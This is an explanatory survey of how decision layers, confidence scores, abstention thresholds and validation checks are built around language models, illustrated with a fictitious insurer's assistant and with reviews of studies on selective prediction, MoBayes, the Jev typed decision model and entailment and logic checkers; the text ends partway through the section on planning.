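# Decision layers, confidence scores and uncertainty estimates around language models: how they are built and whether they improve decisions

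## What a decision layer does and the measures used to judge it

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It answers almost any question, and its wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones. A decision layer is the part of a system, outside the text generation, that determines what happens to each answer without changing the model. It may let the answer through, ask the user for more information, try another model or pass the case to a person. Such a layer is worth building only if readers cannot identify wrong answers from their wording and another signal can be used to identify them.

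### Fluency and correctness

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, asked 15 models the same 737 free-text legal questions, which they had to answer from memory. Language models, including one of the 15 being tested, scored the 11,055 answers from 0 to 1 for relevancy (how directly an answer addresses the question) and for correctness against a reference written by experts. Every model averaged between 0.73 and 0.82 for relevancy, but none averaged above 0.451 for correctness. Across individual answers, the two scores were almost uncorrelated (rank correlation 0.08). Relevancy is not quite the same as fluency, but readers would rarely catch the errors from the answers alone. In a subset of the answers, only 53.2% of 5,140 legal citations were correct, and nearly all the others pointed to a real provision that did not support the claim.

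Training explains part of this. Models learn spelling well because it follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to derive a lower bound on the error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to decline such questions. However, most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing always has the better expected score.

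The difficulty of a question is also a poor guide to whether a model will answer it correctly. Moros Daval (2025), in *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?*, describes models that solve hard tasks but fail easier ones, and that seldom decline to answer. A designer also can't simply rely on a second model to check the answers. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), almost every model acting as judge accepted fewer answers after the experimenters inserted unrelated factual statements into the accompanying reasoning. This suggests that smooth reasoning had led the judges to accept some wrong answers, though unrelated text may also make a judge less likely to accept an answer for other reasons.

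### Reliability as a property of the whole system

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability as a model's capacity to do its job accurately, consistently and robustly. That definition is too narrow for a decision layer, because an action can be wrong even when no single component appears to have failed. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives an example in which a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

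If reliability belongs to the whole system, anyone who claims a system is reliable needs to define failure, state the operating conditions and give evidence from the exact configuration in use. Judging the whole system also changes what counts as success. Pan and colleagues consider a system to have behaved reliably if it detects an unsupported conclusion and either withholds it or sends it to a person.

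Average accuracy does not measure how predictable a system's failures are. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) observes that an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) may succeed 90% of the time and still be unacceptable without supervision if nobody can predict which tasks it will fail.

### One request through the layer

Suppose an insurer runs an assistant that answers customers' questions about their cover. The insurer and all its figures are fictitious. A customer asks whether her home policy pays for a burst pipe when the house has been empty for five weeks.

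The language model drafts the answer "yes, under clause 12." A validation check then tests the answer against something other than the model's own confidence. In this case, a program looks up clause 12 in the customer's policy and confirms that it exists and concerns water damage. Another component gives the answer a confidence score, here 0.80, which is meant to rise with the chance that the answer is right. It might derive the score from the probabilities the model gave to its own words or from the agreement among several drafts.

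The decision policy is the explicit rule that maps scores, check results and costs to an action. This insurer's policy sends an answer to the customer if it passes the check and scores above the threshold of 0.90. Everything else goes to an adviser. This draft passes the check but does not score above 0.90, so the layer withholds it (abstention) and passes the case on (escalation). The adviser reads clause 12 to the end and finds that it excludes houses left empty for more than 30 days. The check missed this because it tested only whether the clause existed and was on the right subject. In another case, the check might catch an error that the score misses.

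### From Chow's reject option to language models

Programs that may decline to answer are much older than language models. They began in pattern recognition, where a program assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for example by deciding which letter a scanned mark represents. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the optimal rule for rejecting inputs and worked out how the error rate and the rejection rate depend on each other. The rule takes the most probable class and rejects the input if that probability falls below a threshold, which depends on how harmful an error is relative to a rejection. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a later study that used remote-sensing images, showed that the rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors.

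El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name selective classification and gave the idea a general form. A selective classifier consists of two functions, one that makes a prediction and one that determines whether to release it. Ideally, its designer could set an error limit, such as 2%, and release the largest share of predictions that keeps the error rate within that limit. El-Yaniv and Wiener also proved that, for linear classifiers, guaranteeing zero error can in the worst case require rejecting every input.

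Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, brought the approach to deep learning with a method that lets the user set a risk level and rejects as many inputs as needed to meet it with high probability. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the later extension of this work to language tasks and then to abstention by large language models. In the terms of *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), the answering model is the predictor and abstention is the reject option. Chow's rule is harder to apply to language models than to classifiers, which assign a probability to each class on a short list. A language model can word the same answer in many ways, so the probability the rule needs can no longer be read directly from the model's output.

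### The basic measures

Over a month, the insurer's assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. In this example, every answer has passed its validation checks, so the decision layer can use only the score to distinguish them. The table groups the answers into four score bands, and its last three columns give the result of accepting each band together with every band above it.

| Score | Answers | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Yield |
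|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 600 | 594 | 6 | 60% | 1% | 59.4% |
| 0.95 | 200 | 190 | 10 | 80% | 2% | 78.4% |
| 0.80 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 90% | 4% | 86.4% |
| 0.36 | 100 | 36 | 64 | 100% | 10% | 90.0% |

Coverage is the share of all cases in which the system's answer is accepted. With the threshold at 0.90, the insurer accepts the top two bands, 800 answers out of 1,000, so coverage is 80%. Selective risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Here 16 of the 800 are wrong, so selective risk is 2%. Yield is the share of all cases in which the answer is both accepted and correct, which is 784 out of 1,000, or 78.4%. It equals coverage multiplied by one minus selective risk.

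A low selective risk means little without the coverage, because a system can usually lower its risk by answering fewer questions. A system that always abstains has zero coverage, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that its selective risk is undefined.

Two further measures describe the score itself and don't depend on the threshold. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. The insurer's score is perfectly calibrated, because 99% of the answers scored 0.99 are right, 95% of those scored 0.95, and so on. A common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which is zero for the insurer's score. It is calculated by sorting answers into bins by score, taking the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of right answers, and averaging the gaps, with more weight on bins that contain more answers.

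Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The insurer's score has an AUROC of 0.91.

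### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold falls. The insurer's selective risk is 1% at 60% coverage, 2% at 80%, 4% at 90% and 10% at full coverage. At full coverage, selective risk always equals the error rate of the model without a layer. The last rise is steep because 64 of the 100 answers added from the bottom band are wrong.

At one extreme, a score unrelated to correctness would give a flat line at 10%, because any selection of answers would contain the same proportion of errors. At the other, a perfect score would keep the risk at zero up to 90% coverage, after which only wrong answers remain. The area under the curve (AURC) summarizes the results across all thresholds in one number, and lower is better.

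The curve also lets us compare systems fairly, at the same coverage. At 60% coverage, the insurer's system has a selective risk of 1%, which is better than a rival's 1.5%. Comparing the rival's 1.5% with the insurer's 2%, which was measured at a different coverage, would wrongly favor the rival. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* therefore compares methods by their risk at matched coverage. Any single score over all questions has to assign abstention a value relative to right and wrong answers, and a higher score does not necessarily reflect better abstention.

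Measured curves can be much worse than the invented one. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested a second-stage self-check on Qwen-1.5B, a small model, using questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark. The self-check ranked answers better than a likelihood-based score did, reducing the error at 50% coverage from 46.2% to 32.1%. But a user who could accept at most 10% error would still have had to withhold more than nine in ten answers, because coverage at that level rose only from 0.2% to 9.6%.

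A good AUROC can hide this problem because it averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers, while the error rate under a strict policy depends on the few wrong answers with the highest scores. In the insurer's case, six wrong answers score 0.99 alongside 594 right ones. No threshold can exclude the six without excluding the whole band, so 1% is the lowest risk this score can deliver. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found similar lower limits on error in practice. They studied entropy-based scores, which treat an answer as safe when the model's output varies little. For one model, the best-known of these scores had an AUROC of 0.844 on trivia questions but gave many right and wrong answers the same near-zero entropy. For another model, on biomedical questions, the entropy-based scores could not bring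 the error down to 15% at any useful coverage. All the models were small (3 to 8 billion parameters), and larger ones may fail differently.

### Calibrated but useless, well ranked but miscalibrated

If the insurer's layer gave every answer a score of 0.90, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, because 90% of the answers are right. They would also be useless for filtering, because any threshold would accept every answer or none. Their AUROC would be 0.5.

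If every right answer scored 0.60 and every wrong answer scored 0.50, the ranking would be perfect, and a threshold of 0.55 would accept exactly the 900 right answers. The scores would still be very inaccurate as probabilities, because answers scored 0.60 would always be right and answers scored 0.50 would always be wrong. The insurer's existing threshold of 0.90 would reject every answer.

When a layer only accepts or withholds answers based on a threshold, its performance depends on how well the score ranks inputs by likely correctness, as *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) also notes. Calibration matters when someone uses the score as a probability, either to weigh it against costs, as in Chow's rule, or to show it to a customer.

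The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It combines both properties, and lower is better. The insurer's four bands get 0.054, the constant score gets 0.090 and the perfectly ranked score gets 0.169. The perfectly ranked score would make the best filter with a suitable threshold, but a designer who chose by Brier score alone would rank it below the constant score, which is useless as a filter.

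Calibration can improve without a matching improvement in discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents built on 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, to rate their own confidence after each task. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on a simulated customer-service benchmark, which had only 26 tasks. On GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant tasks, discrimination barely changed overall and got worse in some of the newest models.

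### Filtering errors out and correcting them

A layer that only accepts or withholds answers cannot correct a wrong one. When the insurer moves from accepting every answer to accepting only the top two bands, selective risk falls from 10% to 2%, but yield also falls, from 90% to 78.4%. Of the 200 withheld answers, 84 are wrong and 116 are right.

Public benchmarks show the same difference between knowing an answer and withholding a bad one. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, reports accuracy over all questions and, separately, a hallucination rate, which is the share of responses that were not correct in which the model gave a wrong answer rather than a partial one or none. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model by the parameter count in its name,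 has the third lowest, at 8%. A model that knows little can still have a low rate if it declines to answer most of the questions it doesn't know. The insurer's filter does well by this measure because it cuts the rate from 100% to about 7%, but customers receive 116 fewer right answers from the assistant.

Correcting an answer requires something the first attempt lacked, such as the right document, a stronger model or a person who knows the policy. If the insurer's advisers answer all 200 withheld questions correctly, yield rises to 98.4%. The remaining 16 errors scored 0.95 or 0.99 and never reach an adviser.

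## Dividing the decision between the language model and other components

With the insurer's filter, the language model still reads the question, interprets the policy and writes the answer. A designer can also give the model a smaller role. The table applies four designs to the burst-pipe question, starting with the one in which the language model decides most.

| Design | What the language model does | What the other components do |
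|---|---|---|
| Filter | Writes "yes, under clause 12" | A check and a threshold release or withhold the answer |
| Explicit policy | Drafts the answer and estimates whether it has all the facts | A written rule chooses between sending the draft, asking the customer a question and calling an adviser |
| Evidence translation | Turns the message into "burst pipe, house empty for 35 days" | A rule engine or statistical engine applies the policy to these facts and decides |
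| Decision-only model | Nothing | A specialized model scores "covered" and "not covered", and the insurer's software acts on the scores |

A filter is the easiest to add. It works on finished answers, so the insurer can put it around any model, replace the model later and still accept questions that nobody foresaw. But if the customer has left out a fact that the answer depends on, the filter may withhold the draft but can't obtain the missing fact. Designs that leave less to the language model give more control over what happens next, but someone has to list in advance the actions, facts or answers that the system can handle.

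### An explicit decision policy

Many systems with several possible actions let the language model choose among them. For example, developers prompt the model to answer if it has enough information and to ask a question if it doesn't, so a single call both assesses the situation and chooses the action. When such a system acts too early, its developers can't easily tell whether the assessment was wrong or the action didn't follow from it. *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (Sun, 2026) proposes separating the assessment from the choice of action.

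Sun describes each decision in three parts. The actions are a finite list, such as sending the draft, asking the customer a question or calling an adviser. The context is all the information relevant to the choice, including the conversation, check results, confidence scores and limits on time or money. The decision function, Sun's term for the decision policy, maps the context to one action. A language model may produce parts of the context, and those parts may be wrong, but the same context always leads to the same action.

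A common decision function picks the action with the highest utility:

δ(c) = the action a in F(c) with the highest U(a, c)

U(a, c) = R(a, c) − Σₖ λₖCₖ(a, c)

Here c is the context and F(c) is the set of actions allowed in that context. R is the reward from an action, each Cₖ is a cost such as money, delay or harm, and λₖ is the weight of that cost.

Suppose a right answer is worth £10 to the insurer, a wrong one does £60 of harm, and an adviser, who always answers correctly, costs £7. All the weights are 1. If p is the probability that the draft is right, sending it has an expected reward of 10p and an expected cost of 60(1 − p), so its utility is 70p − 60. Calling an adviser has a utility of 10 − 7 = 3. The two utilities are equal at p = 0.90, which is the insurer's threshold. The burst-pipe draft scored 0.80, so sending it has a utility of −4 and the case goes to the adviser. If clause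 12 did not exist, the failed check would remove "send" from F(c), whatever the draft's score.

Sun's first experiment used Granite 4 Micro, a small IBM model, to book a meeting. A booking needs four fields: a date, a start time, a duration and the attendees. The request leaves out up to four of these, and in some scenarios it also replaces one with a vague reference such as "Jack's usual slot". In the explicit system, the model marks each field as present or missing and a program counts the marks. If all four are present, the system books the meeting. Otherwise it asks for all the missing fields at once, and after a failed booking it must ask before it tries again. In the comparison system, a short prompt lists the four fields and lets the model choose between asking and booking. Sun ran each of eight scenarios 10 times with a limit of six turns, then repeated the experiment with Llama 3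 8B, a 2024 model. The table gives the success rates.

| Fields missing | Granite, prompt | Granite, explicit policy | Llama 3, prompt | Llama 3, explicit policy | Llama 3, explicit policy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 60% | 100% | 45% | 90% | 95% |
| 4 | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% | 100% |

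With four fields missing, the explicit system built on Granite succeeded in all 10 runs and the prompted one in only one. Separating assessment from action probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The explicit system asks for all the missing fields in one question, while a system that asks for one field at a time has almost no room for a mistake in six turns. The explicit system also has a rule against repeating a failed booking, which is missing from the prompt. The prompted system might have done better with a fuller prompt.

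The dip for Llama 3 with one missing field is a better argument for the design. When the request omitted the duration, only half the runs succeeded. The logs showed that the model correctly marked the duration as the only missing field and the policy correctly chose to ask. But the component that wrote the question asked about the date and start time, which the user had already given. Sun instructed that component to ask only about the missing fields, and success in this scenario rose to 100% with no other change.

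In a second experiment, Sun wrote the policy into the prompt. The task was to find one person among 200 from a partial description. In two of the scenarios, the written policy raised the prompted model's success rate from 85% to 95% and from 95% to 100%, while the explicit system reached 100% in both. In the hardest scenario, the prompted model succeeded 35% of the time with or without the written policy, and the explicit system succeeded every time. But the explicit system kept an updated list of the remaining candidates, and the prompted model never received the update. The result therefore supports tracking the remaining candidates in a program, but it doesn't show that a model with the same information would choose badly.

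The third experiment tested when to stop searching for documents. For 50 of its questions, the first passages did not contain the answer but a further search would find it. On these questions, the prompted model retrieved the answer 12% of the time. The explicit policy, which used the same model to estimate whether the passages were sufficient, retrieved it 86% of the time. (Sun's results table gives 14% and 88%.) In 64% of its failures, the prompted model stopped after stating that the answer was missing, so a correct assessment doesn't guarantee the right action. However, this measure favors any system that keeps searching, because extra passages never count against success. A rule that always fetched the maximum would have scored 100% on these questions without assessing anything, though it would have needed more searches.

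All three experiments used small models on tasks for which Sun could list the fields, attributes and actions beforehand. Sun accepts that stronger models may narrow the gaps. The evidence that an explicit policy makes failures easier to find and repair is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular gain in success.

### A statistical engine that makes the decision

Sun's meeting planner still depends on the language model to judge whether it has enough information. Two works from 2025 had already tried to give such judgments a sounder basis. *DeLLMa*, by Liu, Fu and colleagues, applied decision theory to choices under uncertainty. *BIRD*, by Feng, Zhou and colleagues, applied Bayesian inference, which revises probabilities as evidence arrives. According to *MOBAYES*, by Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues (2026), both still rely on the language model to estimate probabilities. *MOBAYES*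 uses a separate program to estimate them.

The MoBayes system interviews a patient and then either names a disease or defers. Programs that diagnose with rules and probabilities date from the 1970s, but clinicians had to enter the findings in coded form. In MoBayes, the language model codes the findings by turning each reply into an evidence triple of a feature, a value and a confidence weight. For example, "I think I had a fever" becomes (fever, yes, 0.5). The model picks one of five verbal labels for the confidence, and a fixed table converts the label into a number.

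The statistical engine works from a knowledge base, which records how common each disease is and how often patients with that disease have each symptom. After each triple (f, v, c), it updates the probability of every disease d:

new probability of d ∝ old probability of d × [c × P(f = v | d) + (1 − c)]

The engine then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose influenza and a cold are the only possibilities, each with a probability of 50%, and 80% of influenza patients but only 20% of cold patients have a fever. A clear "yes" (c = 1) raises the probability of influenza to 80%. After "I think so" (c = 0.5), the bracket is 0.9 for influenza and 0.6 for a cold, so the probability of influenza rises only to 60%.

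The engine uses the same knowledge base to choose the next question. For each symptom it hasn't asked about, it calculates the expected information gain, which is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that would remain after the answer. In the example, two equally likely diseases amount to 1 bit of uncertainty. Either answer about fever would leave an 80–20 split, or 0.72 bits, so the question gains 0.28 bits. Asking about a cough that is equally common in both diseases would gain nothing. The engine chooses the question with the largest gain, and the language model puts it into ordinary words without receiving the probabilities.

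After a minimum number of questions, MoBayes names the most probable disease as soon as that disease's probability reaches a threshold. If no disease reaches the threshold within the question limit, MoBayes defers. A hospital can change the threshold or replace the knowledge base with one for its own population without retraining the language model.

Kesmen and colleagues compare systems by a combined score, the harmonic mean of coverage and selective accuracy (one minus selective risk):

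score = 2 × selective accuracy × coverage / (selective accuracy + coverage)

The test of MoBayes used 50 simulated patients from DDXPlus, a synthetic dataset that covers 49 diseases. With the small model GPT-5.4-nano handling the language, MoBayes scored 88.0, which combines a selective accuracy of 81.2% with a coverage of 96%. Six frontier models from early 2026 conducted the interviews on their own, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 75.7.

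The combined score is a poor guide to whether deferring is worthwhile, because its formula leaves out how serious a wrong answer is. The insurer's assistant would score 88.1 with its filter (98% accuracy at 80% coverage) and 94.7 without it (90% accuracy at 100% coverage).

Kesmen and colleagues also chose the threshold that scored highest on the same 50 patients they used for the comparison, which normally inflates a result. Here it hardly mattered, because MoBayes still scored about 88 when it had no threshold and diagnosed every patient. Its lead therefore came from better diagnoses, not from well-chosen deferrals.

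A strict threshold reduced errors, but the engine's probabilities were not accurate enough to take at face value. Kesmen and colleagues tried MoBayes with six language models. When they accepted only diagnoses with a probability of at least 0.95, 97% were right with one model, but only 83% to 90% with the other five. Each percentage is based on about 25 to 32 patients. The accuracy of a probability calculated with Bayes' rule depends on the knowledge base, the evidence and the assumptions behind it. MoBayes assumes, for example, that symptoms are independent of each other once the disease is known.

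Better information probably explains much of MoBayes's lead over the standalone models. Its knowledge base for this test came from about 1.03 million records in the same dataset as the test patients, which the standalone models could not access. Kesmen and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which a frontier model supplied both the knowledge base, for 18 diseases, and the simulated patients. With GPT-5.4 as the source, MoBayes scored 83 and GPT-5.4 alone scored 84. With Gemini 3.1, MoBayes scored 78 and Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 83. These figures contradict the paper's conclusion that MoBayes still outperforms the standalone system in this setting. They do support a case for MoBayes on cost, because it came close to GPT-5.4 while using GPT-5.4-nano for the conversation, at roughly a tenth of the price per token. GPT-5.4-nano alone scored only 48.

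MoBayes did not always beat other diagnostic systems either. On 100 cases from AgentClinic-MedQA, a benchmark based on US medical licensing questions, it scored 83. A variant of MEDDxAgent, a rival agent, scored 89, and prompting the model to reason step by step scored 84. All three used GPT-5.4-nano. The benchmark had no patient records to learn from, so a language model again supplied the knowledge base.

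A language model's mistakes can still affect the outcome when another component makes the decision. Kesmen and colleagues examined 83 wrong diagnoses made by MoBayes with the six language models. In 41 of them, the system had recorded more than two symptoms that the patient did not have, because either the simulated patient or the model that read the reply had made an error.

MoBayes also can't diagnose a disease that is missing from its knowledge base. Kesmen and colleagues describe deferral as a safety valve for such cases, but the engine divides all the probability among the diseases on its list. A listed disease could therefore cross the threshold even when the patient has an unlisted one. The DDXPlus test could not measure how often this happens, because every patient in it had a listed disease.

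This design suits decisions where someone can write down the relevant facts and how they affect the outcome. The insurer might not need probabilities, because a program containing the 30-day limit would have rejected the burst-pipe claim once the language model recorded a 35-day absence.

### Models that return only labels and scores

A decision-only model receives a text and a list of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer without generating text. TypeSafe AI, a company founded by Diogo Almeida, opened early access to such a model, Jev, on September 15, 2026. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026) describes it as "unstructured state in, typed probabilistic decisions out". The "state" is whatever text or data the application supplies. The application can ask for a choice from a list, a grade on a scale or the probability that a statement is true.

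Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), a page on an independent benchmark site, describes a message from a customer who complains that a third payout has failed this week and that two contractors need their money by Friday. Jev gave a probability of 0.97 that the message should go to the billing team, 0.89 that it needed a reply that day and 0.66 that the customer was frustrated. Jev answered four questions in 0.45 seconds. Gemini 3.8 Flash took 1.38 seconds and replied in ordinary text, which software would then have to interpret.

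Almeida writes that Jev "can't" hallucinate. This is true in the narrow sense that Jev can only choose from a fixed list of answers. If the insurer offers only "covered" and "not covered", Jev can't cite a clause that doesn't exist. As *JevVibe* (2026) notes, software also never receives a reply that it can't interpret as one of the options. But the list doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. Jev can still wrongly return "covered", with a probability of 0.97, for a house that has been empty for five weeks.

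The list of options can itself cause errors. In a choice question, the probabilities add up to 1 across the options, so one option gets the highest probability even when none is right. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which also studies error guarantees for models of this type, includes a test that removes the correct option, so every possible answer is wrong. Adding an option such as "none of these" helps only if the model selects it at the right times.

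The length of the list also affects accuracy. *JevCascade* (Li and Chen, 2026) tested a small open model with a Jev-like interface on classifying 500 customer requests. Its accuracy was 69.0% when it chose among all 150 possible intents and 95.4% when it chose among five selected ones. A larger model of the same family reached only 80.0% on the full list, so shortening the list raised accuracy more than enlarging the model did. However, 95.4% is possible only if the short list almost always contains the right intent, and a deployed system must draw up that list without knowing the answer.

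The names of the options can change the result even when the application attaches a definition to each one. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, report that Jev's AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.581 when experimenters swapped the names "yes" and "no" but left the definitions in place. Every output was still a valid option. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) reproduces the effect in open models and traces it to the way the prompt presents the options, which suggests that developers could reduce it.

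TypeSafe AI says Jev is about as capable as existing language models on quick decisions and two orders of magnitude faster and more efficient. Independent tests support the claim about speed and efficiency better than the claim about capability. Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 papers from the first nine days after Jev's release. Most of the median response times in these papers were between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds, and several studies reported fees tens to hundreds of times lower than those of frontier models. The speed advantage varied with the task and the comparison, from threefold in the payout example to between 30 and 220 times in one set of grading tasks.

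Jev often matched stronger models on tests that nearly every strong model passes, but fell behind on harder ones. In the reviewed papers, it was 1.3 points behind GPT-6 Astra on RewardBench, where a model judges which of two answers is better, and 19.8 points behind on the hard pairs of a similar test, RM-Bench. Ibrahim and Zaki compared Jev with the best of 19 language models on each of 15 social-science labeling tasks. Jev was behind on 14, and the median gap was 11.6 points on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives every label equal weight. Tang and Zheng suggest that some of these gaps may arise because Jev does not write out intermediate reasoning. According to *Jev-ToM* (2026), Deußer and colleagues tested Jev on 37 datasets and found strong results on many tasks but weaker ones on some sets of labels.

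Restricting the output does not seem to improve accuracy by itself. Developers can get something similar from an ordinary language model by numbering the options, starting the model's reply with "Best answer: [" and reading the probability of each number. Ren and colleagues, whose work Tang and Zheng reviewed, trained the same open model for both kinds of output. The version with a dedicated decision output had an AUROC of 0.974 and the ordinary one 0.950, a difference that was not statistically significant. For a developer who can read an ordinary model's probabilities, Jev's main advantages are therefore its price and speed.

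An application that uses Jev in place of a language model still needs a decision policy. *Jev-IDS* (2026), which uses Jev to detect network intrusions, leaves the surrounding application to decide which scores trigger an alert. Many developers send low-confidence cases to a stronger model or a person, a pattern that TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to its documentation lists as "confidence-gated routing". This requires a confidence threshold based on evidence from the specific task. In one test of whether Jev picked the right software tool, its wrong choices had an average confidence of 0.778, so a threshold of 0.70 would have accepted many of them.

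## Checking outputs with rules, sources, formal logic and other models

A confidence threshold can't stop a wrong answer that has a high score, but a validation check might. However, any check can pass a wrong answer (a miss) or reject a right one (a false alarm).

Suppose the insurer runs five checks on its draft answer about the burst pipe, starting with the one that is narrowest and takes the least effort. The draft says "yes, under clause 12", but doesn't account for the clause's 30-day limit on how long a house can be empty.

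### Format and type checks

The insurer has the model return its answer as a record with three fields: the decision, the clause number and the number of days the house has been empty. A program checks that all three fields are present and that each contains the right type of value. The record "covered, 12, 35" passes, so other software can read it, but any of its values may still be false.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that nearly all models can produce valid JSON, a standard data format, but the values inside are often wrong. At best, models extracted 83.0% of values correctly from text, 67.2% from images and 23.7% from audio. A format check would miss most of these errors. It would also flag a correct value, such as "five weeks", if the field accepts only whole numbers.

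### Business rules and database lookups

A lookup compares a value with data that the insurer trusts. Clause 12 exists in the customer's policy and concerns water damage, so the draft passes this check too. A business rule tests whether the values fit together. The rule "if the house has been empty for more than 30 days, the decision must be 'not covered'" rejects the draft. This works only if someone has written that rule and the record contains the right number. If the model had recorded "five weeks" as 5, the draft would have passed.

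Lookups are poor at catching errors that involve real records. A program that checked only whether a cited provision exists would have missed nearly all the wrong citations that Manrique and colleagues found in answers about Colombian law.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026) measured rules and looser comparisons within one system, HAIMEDA, which helps an expert witness in Germany write reports on damaged medical devices. Before the language model writes a chapter, logical rules check that the expert has supplied the required information. A program then extracts dates, numbers and identifiers from the chapter and compares them with the source material. It accepts "03.11.2024" for "2024-11-03", but flags "BF-1HTJO" because the original identifier ends in a zero, not the letter O. Free-text statements rarely match the source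 word for word, so HAIMEDA scores how similar they are to it in meaning and vocabulary.

Sigloch and Benzmüller ran each component 100 times on test material that included invented statements, altered values and deliberate omissions.

| What HAIMEDA checks | Method | Invented content detected | Missing content detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required inputs | Logical rules | Not applicable | 100% |
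| Dates, numbers, identifiers | Pattern matching | 83% | 90% |
| Key phrases | Semantic rules | 76% | 90% |
| Statements | Similarity scores | 72% | 65% |

The rules noticed 100% of the missing inputs on their list, but that figure does not measure whether the inputs provided were true. Pattern matching missed 17% of invented values, even though comparing two identifiers is exact. One likely reason is that the program must first recognize a value in the text, and its patterns may not cover every way people write such values. Similarity scores did worse because a plausible false statement can closely resemble a true one.

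The tests included correct statements as controls, but the paper reports no false-alarm rate. Without one, the detection rates are hard to interpret, since a check that flagged every statement would detect all the invented ones. In a small trial, one expert wrote three reports with HAIMEDA and three without it. With HAIMEDA, total working time was 30% lower, but the final review took twice as long. False alarms could have lengthened the review, as could the need to read text the expert had not written. Sigloch and Benzmüller did not test HAIMEDA without its checks, so the trial doesn't show how much the checks helped.

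### Comparing each claim with a source

An entailment model predicts whether one text follows from another. This is a stricter test than similarity, because "the policy covers this" and "the policy does not cover this" are very similar but have opposite meanings. A typical check splits an answer into claims and tests whether each one follows from a passage in the source.

For the burst-pipe draft, the result depends on which claim and passage the insurer compares. The claim "clause 12 covers burst pipes" passes because it follows from the first sentence of the clause. The claim "clause 12 covers a burst pipe in a house that has been empty for 35 days" should fail if the passage includes the exclusion. A pass shows that the passage supports the claim, but not that the passage is complete and up to date or that the claim includes every fact that matters.

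*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) compares entailment models, language-model judges and logic-based checks on the same 563 answers to questions about policy documents. Of these, 377 were right. The researchers created most of the 186 wrong answers by altering right ones, for example by removing a necessary condition or reversing the conclusion. They ran every check three times on each answer. The table gives the results for one entailment model, several judges built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers' own logic check.

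| Check | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model (MiniCheck) | 34.9% | 15.6% |
| Judge, prompt from another benchmark | 49.1% | 12.4% |
| Judge, strict prompt with extended reasoning | 8.8% | 45.0% |
| Judge, strict prompt | 6.3% | 64.6% |
| Three strict judgments that must agree | 5.4% | 67.6% |
| Logic check, one translation | 4.8% | 72.0% |
| Logic check, three translations that must agree | 1.8% | 85.1% |

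The checks that missed the fewest wrong answers also raised the most false alarms. Part of the difference may be how strict each check was, so a fairer comparison would set them all to the same false-alarm rate. MiniCheck accepted most of the right answers but missed more than a third of the wrong ones, which is a high rate for an insurer whose typical error is overlooking an exclusion.

### Translation into logic and proof by a solver

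Researchers in automated planning argued early on for pairing a language model with a strict external checker. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, and a program can test it step by step. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed a loop in which a language model suggests a plan, and external checkers test it and return their criticisms to the model for another attempt. The checkers must be sound, meaning that they never pass an incorrect plan. Any plan that leaves the loop is then correct, however unreliable the model is, although a poor model may never produce a plan that passes.

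Kambhampati and colleagues based the proposal on the claim that language models cannot plan or verify plans by themselves. Only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. Claude 3 Opus solved 59.3% of a set of block-stacking tasks, but none when the experimenters gave the actions and objects misleading names. This suggested the model was recalling familiar plans.

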